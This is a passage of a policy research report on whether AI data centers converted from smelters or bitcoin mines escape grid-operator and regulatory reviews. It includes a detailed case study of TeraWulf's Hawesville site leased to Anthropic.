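A leading company has several needs. Its researchers run experiments, most of which never become products. It trains models of different sizes, and then it has to run the finished models for its customers every hour of the day. The totals are in gigawatts:

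- OpenAI's Stargate program has about 7 GW of planned capacity and a target of 10 GW, according to Quartz. Ten gigawatts is 25 smelters of 400 MW, or about as much as the miners in the 2024 count had between them.
- Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's power use could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. If all of that came from gas plants emitting 0.4 tons per MWh, it would correspond to about 9 GW around the clock. The real mix of plants will differ, so this gives only the scale.

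Forecasts for single training systems are heading the same way. Epoch expects the largest site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects 5 GW training systems between 2029 and 2031, with each leading company using another 5 GW to serve its users. This is one person's forecast, and Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt that training will need that much power. If the forecast is right, none of the inherited grid connections described here would come close to supplying 5 GW.

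How much power is enough therefore depends on what an observer is worried about. A commercial company trying to stay at the frontier will outgrow a smelter site, but the site might be enough for a government or company that wanted to train one model in breach of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them, but they think violators of an international agreement would try to be covert, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. The 48 MW of IT power in the H100 example is also below the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking an American site, so a cluster of that size could be missing from its list even if nobody had hidden it.

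### Growth at Pecos

Core Scientific's conversion at Pecos shows that a developer may want more power than it inherits. The company is switching about 300 MW from bitcoin mining to AI. This is load replacement, since the mine was still using the power when the company announced the change. Core Scientific has also contracted for another 300 MW from its utility, and wants the campus to reach as much as 1.5 GW, according to Stephanie. The two blocks of grid power total 600 MW. The company plans to get the rest, up to 900 MW, from a behind-the-meter supply, meaning power that reaches the site without passing through the utility's meter, usually from generators on or beside it.

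The old mine's 300 MW is only a fifth of the planned 1.5 GW, but it would be plenty for training. Core Scientific expects to lease out about 1 GW of the 1.5 GW. In the same proportion, the original 300 MW would give tenants about 200 MW, enough to power four of the H100 runs in the worked example at once. The company is expanding because it rents space to AI companies and can lease more capacity than the old mine could supply.

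The expansion produces signals that a quiet conversion would lack. Core Scientific has signed a new utility contract, bought more than 200 acres nearby and begun a large construction project. It has also announced a plan to borrow $3.3 billion for data centers in Texas and three other states. Generators for several hundred megawatts would also be conspicuous, and Epoch AI notes that gas turbines in the United States need an air-quality permit. Even the first stage involves visible work, because the company is building new data halls rather than just putting AI chips into the mining sheds. It has finished the foundations of the first hall and expects the first capacity in 2027.

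Other developers are expanding too. NYDIG has asked for another 200 MW at Massena East. Voltgrid News reported that Galaxy registered a fifth building at Helios on November 23, 2026. The registration lists 349,594 square feet of floor space, a cost of $1.3 billion and a completion date of June 2028. A public record with these details is an excellent lead for outside researchers.

These cases are weaker evidence about sites whose owners don't want to expand. Developers like Core Scientific and Galaxy need tenants and lenders, which gives them a reason to announce more megawatts. An owner who needed only the first 300 MW at Pecos could skip the second utility contract, the extra land and the on-site generation. But the site would still have a new data hall, and the utility might still study the new equipment even if the total load stayed the same.

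## Does reusing an existing grid connection avoid a new-load review?

It depends on what the old site was doing and where it is. A developer who reuses a closed smelter's connection will almost certainly face a review, because all the power the data center draws is new demand. A bitcoin miner in Texas who swaps mining machines for AI chips and draws no more power than before can probably avoid the main reviews.

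Grid rules don't share a definition of a new load. Depending on the rule, the trigger for a review can be a request for more power, a new customer or contract, equipment that behaves differently on the grid, or a new category of use for the power. The hypothetical 400 MW site from earlier provides three cases for testing these triggers. Idle-site reuse raises its demand from almost nothing to 400 MW, load replacement keeps demand at 400 MW, and shared supply adds 40 MW of computers to a plant already using 360 MW.

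### More power than before

Texas has some of the most detailed rules. ERCOT's planning guide requires a study for any new large load (at least 75 MW at a single site). It also requires one for a change that "increases the aggregate peak Demand of the Facility by 75 MW or more", or that moves or adds a connection on a different circuit.

Shared supply falls below this threshold because it raises the total by only 40 MW. Load replacement doesn't raise the peak, so it needs a study only if the developer moves the connection or ERCOT treats a data center that replaces a smelter as a new large load. At Pecos, the first 300 MW of AI computing fits within what the bitcoin mine was using, but the second 300 MW is four times the threshold.

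When a data center reuses an idle site, the size of the load increase depends on the baseline. A 400 MW data center at a former 400 MW smelter would be no increase over the smelter's peak demand, but a 400 MW increase over last year's. ERCOT's current system-wide study, Batch Zero, points toward using the recent baseline. ERCOT treats large loads that were running before March 25, 2022 as existing demand that needs no further study, but it normally counts them at the peak demand in its latest annual survey. A smelter that closed years ago would have little demand to report, so its old right to 400 MW might count for little, although a developer with an active supply contract could dispute that.

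A new-load review can tie up a lot of money and delay a project. Projects that ERCOT had to study in Batch Zero generally had to post $50,000 of security per megawatt for grid upgrades ($20 million for 400 MW) and plan on getting their first power no earlier than January 2028. Projects that didn't qualify by the July 2026 deadlines have to wait for a later study. A working Bitcoin mine already has power, so its connection is probably worth much more than that of a closed smelter of the same size.

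Texas also has a 2025 state law on large loads, Senate Bill 6. The House version of the bill limited the new standards to customers "requesting a new or expanded interconnection" at a site above a certain size. The law firm Foley & Lardner gives that size as 75 MW in its guide, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

ERCOT's rule is based on how much load a site adds, whereas the law is based on the site's total load once somebody requests a new or larger connection. A 400 MW plant that needed a larger connection for another 40 MW would be under ERCOT's threshold but well over the law's. In the shared-supply example, the computers use spare capacity, so the owner doesn't need to request a new or larger connection. The law also counts "a successor in interest" as a large load customer, so a buyer who takes over a project takes on its obligations.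 Buying a site is not by itself a request for a connection, though.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, studies loads above 10 MW that connect at 115 kilovolts (kV) or higher, and loads of 80 MW or more at lower voltages. NYDIG's application for another 200 MW at Massena East is far above both thresholds. Replacing mining machines within the existing 435 MW would add no load, and National Grid's phrase "new load or load increase" doesn't obviously cover that change.

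The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Pacific Northwest, has had a test for changed plants since the Northwest Power Act of 1980 created a category called the "new large single load". A load qualifies if it raises a local utility's power needs by "ten average megawatts or more in any consecutive twelve-month period", unless the utility had committed to serve the load before September 1979. Ten average megawatts is 10 MW used continuously for a year, or 87,600 MWh.

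Under Bonneville's rule, a utility can't buy power for a new large single load at the agency's cheapest rate. The threshold is an average of 10 MW over a year, so idle-site reuse at 400 MW would far exceed it, and so would shared supply at 40 MW running all year. Load replacement is less certain, because Bonneville first has to decide whether the computers belong to the same facility as the old plant. Its contracts list factors to consider, including who operates the load, where it is and whether it serves a single manufacturing process. Computing is a different process from making aluminum, which gives Bonneville a reason to treat the data center as a new load even if the site's power use hasn't changed.

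Bonneville's test could matter at Intalco, the closed smelter in Washington. The smelter bought power directly from Bonneville, so a data center supplied by a local public utility would add its whole load to that utility's purchases.

### A new customer or a new contract

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or explain how to fix them. NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation from an association of state consumer advocates, lists the six as PJM, SPP, MISO and the operators for New York, California and New England. PJM runs the country's largest grid, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

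In the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) addressed to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as "a new, commercial or industrial customer, located at a single site", with a peak of 50 MW or more and a connection above 69 kV. It left out loads that share a connection with a power plant, which it is dealing with separately.

This definition depends on who counts as a new customer. A company that buys an idle smelter and signs its own power contract presumably does, while a miner that converts halls it already owns presumably doesn't. A smelter that keeps its account and rents part of its site to a computing company presumably doesn't either. Such shared supply would also avoid the review because of its size, since 40 MW of computers is below 50 MW even if PJM treated the tenant as a separate customer.

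The question is hardest to answer when a company buys a working Bitcoin mine, takes over its account and replaces the machines, because the customer changes while demand stays the same. FERC's reasons for acting suggest that it cares more about demand. It was worried about growth, and PJM expected its peak to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. A buyer could argue that FERC's concern doesn't apply to a site with no growth. PJM could reply that FERC also wanted studies to reflect how large loads behave, which changes when the machines are replaced.

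The orders didn't change any grid operator's rules by themselves. Their reforms are meant to apply going forward, and Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* emphasizes FERC's promise not to disrupt existing agreements. The grid operators originally had until August 17 to respond, but Howland (2026) reported that FERC had moved the deadline to mid-November, and the Organization of MISO States' *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026) gave November 17 as MISO's date. Any new definition still needs FERC's approval before it can apply to anyone.

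These six orders also don't cover large parts of the country, including most of the Southeast and much of the West. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) notes that FERC could still give directions to transmission companies there.

State regulators provide an older check. Very large customers often buy power under a special contract instead of the standard price list. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reports that state commissions typically approve these contracts, either individually or under a standing tariff (a published set of prices and terms). Signing a new contract triggers this review, so it can catch even a conversion that needs no additional power. The Hawesville conversion has its own proceeding in Kentucky.

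All three types of conversion could need a new contract, but reusing an idle site is the most likely to, because the old contract may have ended when the smelter closed. A miner or a working plant can stay on its existing contract if the terms allow the new equipment. However, special contracts often contain terms that complicate a change of owner or use. New Mexico's survey was mainly about who pays when a large customer leaves early, and the tariffs it describes include minimum monthly bills, exit fees and limits on how fast demand may rise. A utility that has protected itself against a customer leaving will also want to know who is taking over the site.

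### Equipment that behaves differently on the grid

Computers are much more sensitive than potlines to brief drops in voltage, and large computing sites can switch themselves off or move to backup power all at once. In July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* cited several disturbances that computing loads had caused or made worse, including one involving bitcoin mines. Engineers therefore have a reason to review a change of equipment even when total demand stays the same.

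Texas adopted such a rule on July 9, requiring large computing sites to "ride through" short disturbances instead of dropping off the grid. If the voltage falls to between 50% and 80% of normal, for example, a site has to stay connected for at least half a second. Once the voltage recovers, demand has to return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), a customer whose site fails to meet these requirements has to find the cause and report it within 90 days of a request. ERCOT can order a dangerous site to disconnect.

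The rule exempts a computing site if it was running by November 14, 2025, or had permission to start by then. Some sites with signed agreements and paid-up security are also exempt. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later increases its peak demand by 75 MW or more, the same threshold that triggers an interconnection study.

ERCOT's exemption treats mines very differently from smelters. A February 2026 ERCOT draft defined the affected sites as large loads where computing makes up "50% or greater of the Demand at the site", and named both data centers and cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT later renamed the category from "electronic" to "computational" load. A mine that was running before the cutoff is therefore already in the category, and it appears to keep the published exemption even if it replaces all its chips, as long as its peak demand doesn't rise by 75 MW. A smelter or steel mill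 was never in the category, so a data center that replaces one has no such exemption. In the shared-supply example, computing is 10% of the site's demand, well under the draft's 50% threshold.

ERCOT kept its cutoff date despite requests for a later one, which would have exempted more sites. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, first asked for January 2027 and then for June 30, 2026, while the power company Vistra suggested July 10, 2026. The Texas Blockchain Council and a group of industrial customers went further and argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such requirements on electricity customers.

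Older industries have also helped shape these exemptions. When ERCOT was writing its interconnection rules in 2024, steel mills asked it to clarify that the rules applied only to new or modified loads, according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2024). The mills reasonably wanted to keep operating without new paperwork, but protecting existing loads also helps whoever takes over the connection, unless the rule treats a change of equipment as a modification.

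ERCOT requires developers to report a change to a project's "load composition, technology, or parameters" during the interconnection study, so a developer who applied to build a Bitcoin mine and then chose AI chips instead would have to tell the utility. This requirement is part of the interconnection process, which a mine that has been running for years has already completed.

European rules focus more on the equipment itself. The European Union's 2016 network code on demand connection mostly applies to new sites, but it also covers an existing site "modified to such an extent that its connection agreement must be substantially revised". Owners have to tell the grid operator in advance if they plan to modernize a plant or replace equipment in a way that affects the site's technical capabilities. If the operator thinks the site needs a new agreement, it has to notify the national regulator,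 which decides how much of the code applies.

Replacing a potline with computers would almost certainly require notice under this code, even at the same power. Mine conversions probably would too, since the power supplies and cooling change along with the chips. Where computers are added to a shared supply, the result would depend on how much they affect the site as a whole. Britain's Grid Code is similar. It can treat a change in how a customer operates its equipment as a modification if the change may have a material effect on the grid company or other users. In both systems an engineer has to judge what counts as material or substantial, so neither guarantees a full study. But both require the owner to give notice first, which the 75 MW test in Texas doesn't.

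### A new category of use

Some rules apply to a site because it does computing, whether or not its load is new. The most important American one is almost finished. NERC keeps a register of the companies that must follow its reliability standards, and it wants to add large computing sites. FERC quotes NERC's proposed definition of a computational load as "power demand from information technology equipment, such as servers, storage, and networking hardware", and has told NERC to file standards by the end of 2026.

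In its first draft, in April, NERC proposed to register sites of at least 20 MW that connected at 60 kV and had more than 1 MW of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In August it raised the thresholds and split the new category into owners and operators (AMPYX CYBER, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The version that passed its final ballot in October covers computing loads of 50 MW or more at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

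If FERC approves it, this register would cover idle-site reuse and the replacement of a smelter or steel mill, but the higher threshold would leave out some smaller sites. The 40 MW of computers in the shared-supply example and the 37 MW cluster of B200 chips in the earlier training example would have had to register under the April draft but not under the October version. NERC is trying to prevent blackouts, and sites of that size may well be too small to cause one.

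NERC's new category also includes mines. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) describes standards that would require both AI facilities and cryptocurrency operations to provide information. A large mine would therefore already be on the register when it switched to AI, and the switch would appear there only if the registration form included a question about it or someone kept the entry up to date.

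For now, a computing company has to register with NERC only if it fits an existing category. Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, list the likely ones, such as owners of transmission equipment or large generators. The owner of an old smelter might have to register if the site has its own high-voltage lines. NERC sent its May alert on computing loads to companies already registered and required them to respond by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC therefore gets information about these sites from the utilities that serve them.

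PJM has proposed its own data center register. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported in July that large energy users could have their power cut during shortages under the plan. The register would be useful to observers, but the threat of losing power gives owners a reason to argue that they don't belong on it.

Since November 2024, Texas's utility commission has required bitcoin mines above 75 MW to register if they can interrupt at least 10% of their demand, and to report their location, ownership and electricity demand every year, according to POWER Magazine. The rule covers only facilities that add virtual currency transactions to a ledger, so a mine that switched entirely to AI would presumably drop off the register. An official with the list and the site's power data would have good reason to ask about a mine that had stopped reporting but still drew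 300 MW.

New York may eventually distinguish between types of computing. In February 2026, the state's Public Service Commission opened case 26-E-0045 to rewrite its rules for large loads, which by then accounted for 11.9 gigawatts of requests to NYISO. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), the commission promised criteria "to define the class of facilities to be considered" large loads, and subcategories for data centers and other types. It hasn't yet set a size or decided whether a changed site counts. Its staff has until February 2027 to publish recommendations.

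New York has used a category like this before. In 2018, the commission let some upstate municipal utilities charge "high density load" customers separately, because data centers and bitcoin mines were using up the towns' allocations of cheap hydropower and forcing them to buy more expensive power for everyone. The policy was based on the kind of customer as well as the number of megawatts, and a site that switched from mining to AI would have stayed in the same category.

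Maryland bills introduced in February 2026 defined a category of customers by their pattern of demand, covering those of at least 25 MW with a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) above 80%. A smelter, a busy data center and a Bitcoin mine that rarely shuts down could all qualify, so this kind of rule would cover a site both before and after a conversion. Regulators could use it to locate large, steady loads, but not to determine what the power is used for.

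The European Union has a far lower reporting threshold. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity have had to report their energy use and other figures every year. All three types of conversion would exceed that threshold many times over.

China has at least two relevant sets of rules. Under its national rules for electricity supply, a customer must apply to the grid company before transferring an account to a new owner or moving to a different price category. But China has been merging its industrial and commercial prices into one category since 2023, so a smelter that became a data center might not change category at all. Under the second set of rules, officials review the energy use of investment projects that will consume 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year, a constant load of only about 0.6 MW. Any conversion large enough to matter here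 would use more than that, so it would need a review if officials treated it as a new project. It is much less clear how they handle a plant that keeps its connection and changes its use.

### Who sees the result

Outside observers can learn very little from a review in Texas, because ERCOT keeps project details confidential. Older files are also scattered because, according to ERCOT, each transmission company ran its own process before March 2022.

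ERCOT itself may learn a good deal about these projects. Some developers who wanted a project that wasn't yet running to count as existing demand in Batch Zero had to swear that they had a binding contract of at least five years with the company that would use the power. ERCOT can ask for supporting documents and check sites until April 2027, and it removes a project from the study if a sworn statement turns out to be materially false. A government with access to these files would know much more than a researcher with satellite images.

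State contract cases are usually more open, although the company names in them can be confusing. When New Mexico approved a special contract for Facebook in 2016, Facebook was acting through a subsidiary called Greater Kudu LLC, so anyone searching the records for Facebook would have had to know that name or read the filings.

A rule adopted by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) also requires commission approval before a large load can share a site with an existing power plant. That creates a case outside ERCOT's confidential process. The rule could apply to a smelter or Bitcoin mine beside a power plant, but sharing a site with a factory doesn't trigger it.

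The six FERC cases are public too, but they are about general rules and won't list every converted site. Individual projects appear when somebody files a contract or starts a dispute. In August, Howland described filings in which Microsoft and another developer disputed the terms of service for planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. A developer satisfied with its utility would have had less reason to appear in those filings.

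NERC's register could become the most useful source for outsiders. NERC publishes the names and roles of registered companies. If it does the same for computing sites, anyone could look for unfamiliar names, though the list might not include a site's address or the owner of its chips.

### Which conversions the rules catch

Here is how the main rules would probably apply to the 400 MW example:

| Rule | Idle-site reuse | Load replacement | Shared supply (40 MW of computers) |
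|---|---|---|---|
| Texas interconnection study | Probably | Only if the peak rises by 75 MW, the connection moves or ERCOT calls the load new | No |
| Texas ride-through rule | Yes | Yes for a smelter or mill; no for an older mine | No, on the draft definition |
| FERC's suggested definition | Yes | Unclear if the site changes hands; otherwise no | No |
| State approval of special contracts | Usually | If the contract changes | If the contract changes |
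| NERC register, if approved | Yes | Yes, but a large mine would already be on it | No |
| Bonneville's price test | Yes | Depends on whether it counts as the same facility | Yes |
| EU connection code | Yes | Advance notice, then the operator decides | Advance notice if it affects the site's technical capabilities |

Projects that reuse an idle site are the least likely to escape review. Every former smelter described earlier, including Hawesville, is in this group, so grid rules handle the most discussed conversions best. AI computing could much more plausibly go unnoticed under an old power allocation if it replaced the load at a bitcoin mine, because the site's demand, owner and broad category can all stay the same. In Texas, the site can also keep the mine's exemptions.

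Shared supply is also easy to miss, but because most American thresholds are too high. The exceptions are Bonneville's 10 average megawatts and NYISO's 10 MW for high-voltage connections. Even those might not apply if the factory cut its own demand by as much as the computers added. Only a rule based on equipment or use would clearly apply.

The American rules also make little distinction between AI and other computing. The Texas mine register separates bitcoin from everything else, and New York might create finer categories. Otherwise, the rules treat all server halls alike, and a new tenant with different chips doesn't necessarily trigger a review. Grid engineers mostly don't need to know whose model is running, so a government that wanted to find AI training would have to ask for that information itself.

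## What did the public record show when a Kentucky smelter became an Anthropic data center?

TeraWulf announced its purchase of the Hawesville smelter 19 months before it planned to switch on the first computers. When it named Anthropic as the tenant, 14 months before that date, the public record already included the power contract, the list of equipment the utility would replace and the month when power demand would start to rise. Hawesville is a favorable case for observers because the project reuses an idle site and the buyer wanted attention. It also shows which facts the law required to be disclosed and which TeraWulf chose to publish.

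### From the last aluminum to the approval

Century Aluminum smelted aluminum at Hawesville from 1969 to 2022. After production stopped, the local utility, Big Rivers Electric Corporation, kept maintaining about 482 MW of transmission capacity that carried very little load. Big Rivers is a cooperative that supplies smaller cooperatives, including Kenergy, which sells the power to customers around Hawesville. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026) puts Big Rivers' lost transmission revenue since the closure at about $40 million, so the utility had good reason to want another large customer in the same place.

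Century sold the site to a TeraWulf subsidiary on February 2, 2026, and TeraWulf announced the deal the same day. About 200 people came to TeraWulf's first public meeting on February 24. TeraWulf signed a power agreement with Big Rivers and Kenergy on March 20. Big Rivers filed the agreement with the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, on April 14 and asked for it to take effect a month later.

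The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) of May 12 suspended the agreement until October 13 and opened an investigation into whether its terms were reasonable. Most of the detail about Hawesville comes from the questions that followed. In a motion asking the commission to hurry, TeraWulf (2026) cited two earlier contracts with the same pricing structure by tariff-filing number rather than case number. This suggests that the commission sometimes approves such deals without a full investigation, in which case much less would become public.

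TeraWulf wanted the commission to decide by July 27 because it doubted that it could finance the project economically without a final order. On July 6 it announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic. The commission heard from residents at the county high school on the evening of July 27 and approved the contract on August 21. It found that the contract adequately protected other customers and set fair rates, according to News From The States.

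### How early each fact came out

TeraWulf's motion gave September 2027 as the month when its load would start to rise, with the full 482 MW by the end of that year. Counting back from September 1, 2027, to the nearest half month:

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Months before planned power-up |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The sale, and TeraWulf's plan for the site | 19 |
| February 24 | Up to 480 MW, for cloud and AI customers | 18 |
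| April 14 | The power contract, with a maximum of 482 MW | 16.5 |
| May 27 | The start date and the schedule for reaching full load | 15 |
| June 11 | The new substation, the upgrades and about 370 MW of computing | 14.5 |
| June 29 | Cooling, backup power and permanent jobs | 14 |
| July 6 | Anthropic as the tenant | 14 |
| August 21 | The regulator's approval | 12.5 |

The actual warning time may be longer, because the project could run late. Approval came 25 days after the date TeraWulf had requested, and going from zero to 482 MW in about four months would be a steep increase. The contract also allows for long delays, since neither party can terminate it over unfinished construction until three years after it takes effect.

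Detection at Hawesville therefore came well over a year before the first AI load, but shortly after the earliest preparations. The environmental studies that TeraWulf filed in August include a habitat assessment dated December 19, 2025, 45 days before the sale. The power agreement was not public until Big Rivers filed it, 25 days after it was signed. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Case Filings for* (2026), the online docket for case 2026-00115, lists the contract under May 1, so an observer who checked only the docket would have found it another 17 days later.

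The use of several names also makes the project harder to trace. The customer in the contract is Justified DataPower LLC, and TeraWulf calls the site the Justified Data Campus. The grid operator's pricing point for the site was still called "BREC.Century" when the parties signed. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Post Case Referenced Correspondence for* (2026), which lists papers filed after the decision, includes a noise study whose file name refers to a "Raylan Data Center". These names would not have misled anyone for long, because the case title identifies Justified DataPower as a TeraWulf subsidiary. But an automatic search for "TeraWulf" could miss some of the grid data, and a search for "Anthropic" would have found nothing in the April filing.

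### Old lines and a new substation

TeraWulf's slides for the February meeting listed an existing substation among the site's attractions, but by June the company had decided to build another. Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) explains that the data center will use the old Coleman switchyard and its five 161 kV lines, but Big Rivers will disconnect those lines from Century's substation and attach them to a new one that TeraWulf will own. Big Rivers will also add two fiber-optic cables for the relays that detect faults. This part of the work should cost about $3.6 million.

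Big Rivers plans to spend another $7.7 million replacing aging switchyard equipment, including nine circuit breakers, 18 disconnect switches, 15 surge arresters, and the relays and meters for all five lines. TeraWulf has to pay the full $11.3 million in advance, which is about 0.3% of the $3.5 billion to $4 billion it expects to spend on the buildings and permanent infrastructure.

These upgrades weaken the argument that a data center using an old power allocation produces no signs of new load. The data center's maximum demand is 482 MW, exactly what TeraWulf says the smelter used, yet it still needs a new substation. The existing connection has spared TeraWulf the cost and delay of new high-voltage lines, but a new substation is one of the most visible signs of a large new electricity user. Another buyer might be able to use the old substation if it were newer or better placed, so this one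 case can't show how common such upgrades are.

The contract gives Big Rivers a detailed view of the site's electricity use. TeraWulf has to estimate its demand for every hour of the following day, and Big Rivers installs and maintains the meters. Anyone else will learn much less from the bills, because for the first six years after completion TeraWulf pays transmission charges and fees on at least 482 MW, even if it uses less. Kenergy and Big Rivers may enter the premises to carry out the contract, but the agreement defines the premises as the substation, meters and similar equipment and excludes "the data center itself", so they have no contractual right to look at the computers.

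The utilities can cut the site's power to fix local voltage problems, protect the wider grid or follow MISO's orders. In the most serious emergencies, Energy Emergency Alert Level 3, they may cut TeraWulf before almost any other customer. Big Rivers told the attorney general that at this level the grid is short of energy and its operator has to order rotating blackouts. Big Rivers won't use the clause merely because power is expensive. It slightly exaggerates when it describes TeraWulf as "first in line", because customers on interruptible rates, who have already agreed to occasional cuts, come before it.

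### Did the old connection need an engineering study?

In *Commission Staff's First Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), the Kentucky Public Service Commission's staff asked whether the utility had studied how the new load would affect transmission reliability, generation reserves and existing customers, and requested copies of any studies. The next day, the attorney general asked for all the analysis Big Rivers had done before signing.

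Big Rivers told the attorney general that its due diligence had consisted of negotiating a contract that put the risks on TeraWulf. The analysis it supplied consisted of seven models of TeraWulf's future bills under different power prices. Big Rivers mentioned no engineering study. Somebody must have done some engineering to arrive at nine circuit breakers and $7.7 million, but working out which old parts to replace takes much less work than modeling the whole grid with a new load on it.

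The agreement is less clear about whether a study is needed. It does not take effect until the parties have every approval MISO requires for operation at 482 MW and Century's transmission rights, or equivalent service, have passed to Big Rivers. MISO might require a study before giving its approval. But under the agreement the site "will continue to be designated as Network Load", meaning demand the utilities already serve through the transmission system, so the utilities could argue that this is an existing connection with a new customer. The commission did not ask for an electrical study when it approved the deal. Of the seven directives in its final order, the only one about studies requires TeraWulf to file its noise assessment and air modeling.

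The evidence doesn't establish that anyone had to carry out a new interconnection study, and Big Rivers' reply to the attorney general is some evidence that no one did have to. Its separate reply to the commission's staff, filed on June 11 and replaced the next day, is the document most likely to show whether Big Rivers did one anyway. The answer matters less to an outside observer because the contract review happened either way and made more information public than a confidential grid study would have.

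### 482, 480, 401 and 370 megawatts

The site's power supply is 482 MW, which TeraWulf rounded to "up to 480 MW of gross capacity" in its February slides. Both figures are for power delivered to the site, before cooling and electrical losses.

The other two figures are for the computers. TeraWulf told the attorney general in June that the buildings would hold about 370 MW of computing, while other accounts of the project give 401 MW. Dividing the supply by these figures gives ratios of 1.30 and 1.20, respectively. Both are believable as a PUE at peak demand because they are within the range Epoch AI uses for planning, though the 401 MW figure requires a more efficient building.

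TeraWulf's cost estimate may explain why both capacity figures appear. The company estimated a total of $3.5 billion to $4 billion, based on $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing. Dividing the low total by the low unit cost gives 368 MW, and dividing the high total by the high unit cost gives 400 MW. The estimate may have allowed for two designs, or the design may have improved between June and the later figure. The 31 MW difference is enough to run about 21,000 H100s, using the earlier allowances for servers and other equipment.

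Anthropic expects to spend about $10 billion on server racks and other equipment, which brings the total cost to around $14 billion. That total is also consistent with Epoch's average cost, at which 370 MW would come to $14.1 billion and 401 MW to $15.2 billion.

### What TeraWulf had to explain about the buildings

The utility, Big Rivers Electric Corporation, didn't know several of the most useful facts about Hawesville. When the commission's staff asked about cooling, backup power, jobs and environmental studies, Big Rivers replied each time that it didn't have the information and had forwarded the question to TeraWulf (*Response to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information*, 2026).

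Each of the two planned buildings has a closed-loop cooling system that holds about 1.39 million gallons. TeraWulf expects to draw 400,000 to 600,000 gallons from wells on the site for the first filling and to have the rest delivered already mixed with antifreeze. In very hot weather, for perhaps 150 hours a year, it may also spray water on the outdoor coolers. These amounts are small compared with the roughly 550,000 gallons the smelter used every day. But the February slides for residents had included a promise of "NO process water withdrawals", so the answers to the regulator were more accurate.

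TeraWulf plans only 10 MW of temporary backup generation across both buildings, about 2% of the site's supply, to keep the network rooms and building systems running in an emergency. The AI servers would presumably shut down in a power cut unless Anthropic adds batteries. Observers who expect rows of generators beside an AI data center could underestimate this one.

TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people permanently:

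- 56 operators, 16 of them relief staff
- 15 operations and maintenance technicians
- 7 IT technicians
- 5 facilities workers
- 4 security staff
- 8 managers, supervisors and specialists

TeraWulf guessed, from its experience at another site, that Anthropic might need up to 95 more people. That would bring the total to as many as 190, less than a third of the smelter's old workforce. Construction should employ 800 to 1,000 people.

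By the end of June, TeraWulf had completed two contamination assessments of the site, as well as assessments of wetlands, endangered species and cultural remains. It was still studying noise and air quality. It filed environmental studies with the commission on August 18, along with a request to keep some material confidential, and filed the noise report on August 27.

The confidential parts of the contract mostly concern prices, and even those can be estimated. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual bill of roughly $233 million. If the site drew 482 MW all year, it would use about 4.2 million MWh, at an average price of around $55 per MWh. That is well above what SAFE says a new smelter can afford and far below what Alcoa's Molly Beerman says data centers pay. The average would be higher if the site ran below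 full power.

In the first round of questions, the commission's staff sent 26 numbered questions and the attorney general sent 14, about credit, curtailment, upgrades and jobs. Neither asked what the computing was for, or whether the tenant would train models or run finished ones. That is reasonable for officials whose job is to protect electricity customers, but it means an AI inspector can learn little about how Anthropic will use the site, even from an unusually thorough power case.

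### What brought each fact into the open

The best technical information became public because of the grid contract. Big Rivers needed the commission's permission to serve TeraWulf on special terms, so it had to file the 482 MW maximum, the curtailment rights and the plan to reuse Century's connection. The commission's investigation then added details about the upgrades, cooling and backup power. Filings can continue to reveal such information because the final order requires the commission's approval for any future amendment. If TeraWulf wanted to power the computers from on-site generators, for example, it would have to renegotiate the contract and return to the commission.

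Stock-market disclosure rules probably explain why the earliest news and the lease became public. TeraWulf trades on Nasdaq, and American listed companies generally have to report major agreements within four business days. A $200 million purchase and a 20-year lease would be hard to leave out. The rules don't always require a company to name its customer, and on June 11 TeraWulf was still referring to an unnamed tenant.

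TeraWulf also disclosed a lot voluntarily. It launched a website on the day of the sale, took out a full-page ad in the local newspaper, held a hiring fair and met contractors. The February slides gave the size of the site seven weeks before the contract filing did. Such publicity helps a company win over neighbors and lenders, but the company can easily stop it.

The fourth source, a plan required by the state, came late. On August 6, Governor Andy Beshear ordered data center developers to explain how they would get their electricity and protect household customers from the cost, Glasgow News 1 reported. TeraWulf submitted its plan eight days later. The plan for Hawesville mostly repeated the docket, but it put the contract, the slides and several sworn answers in one document. The order could matter more at a site with no contested power contract.

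### What would remain for a private or state owner

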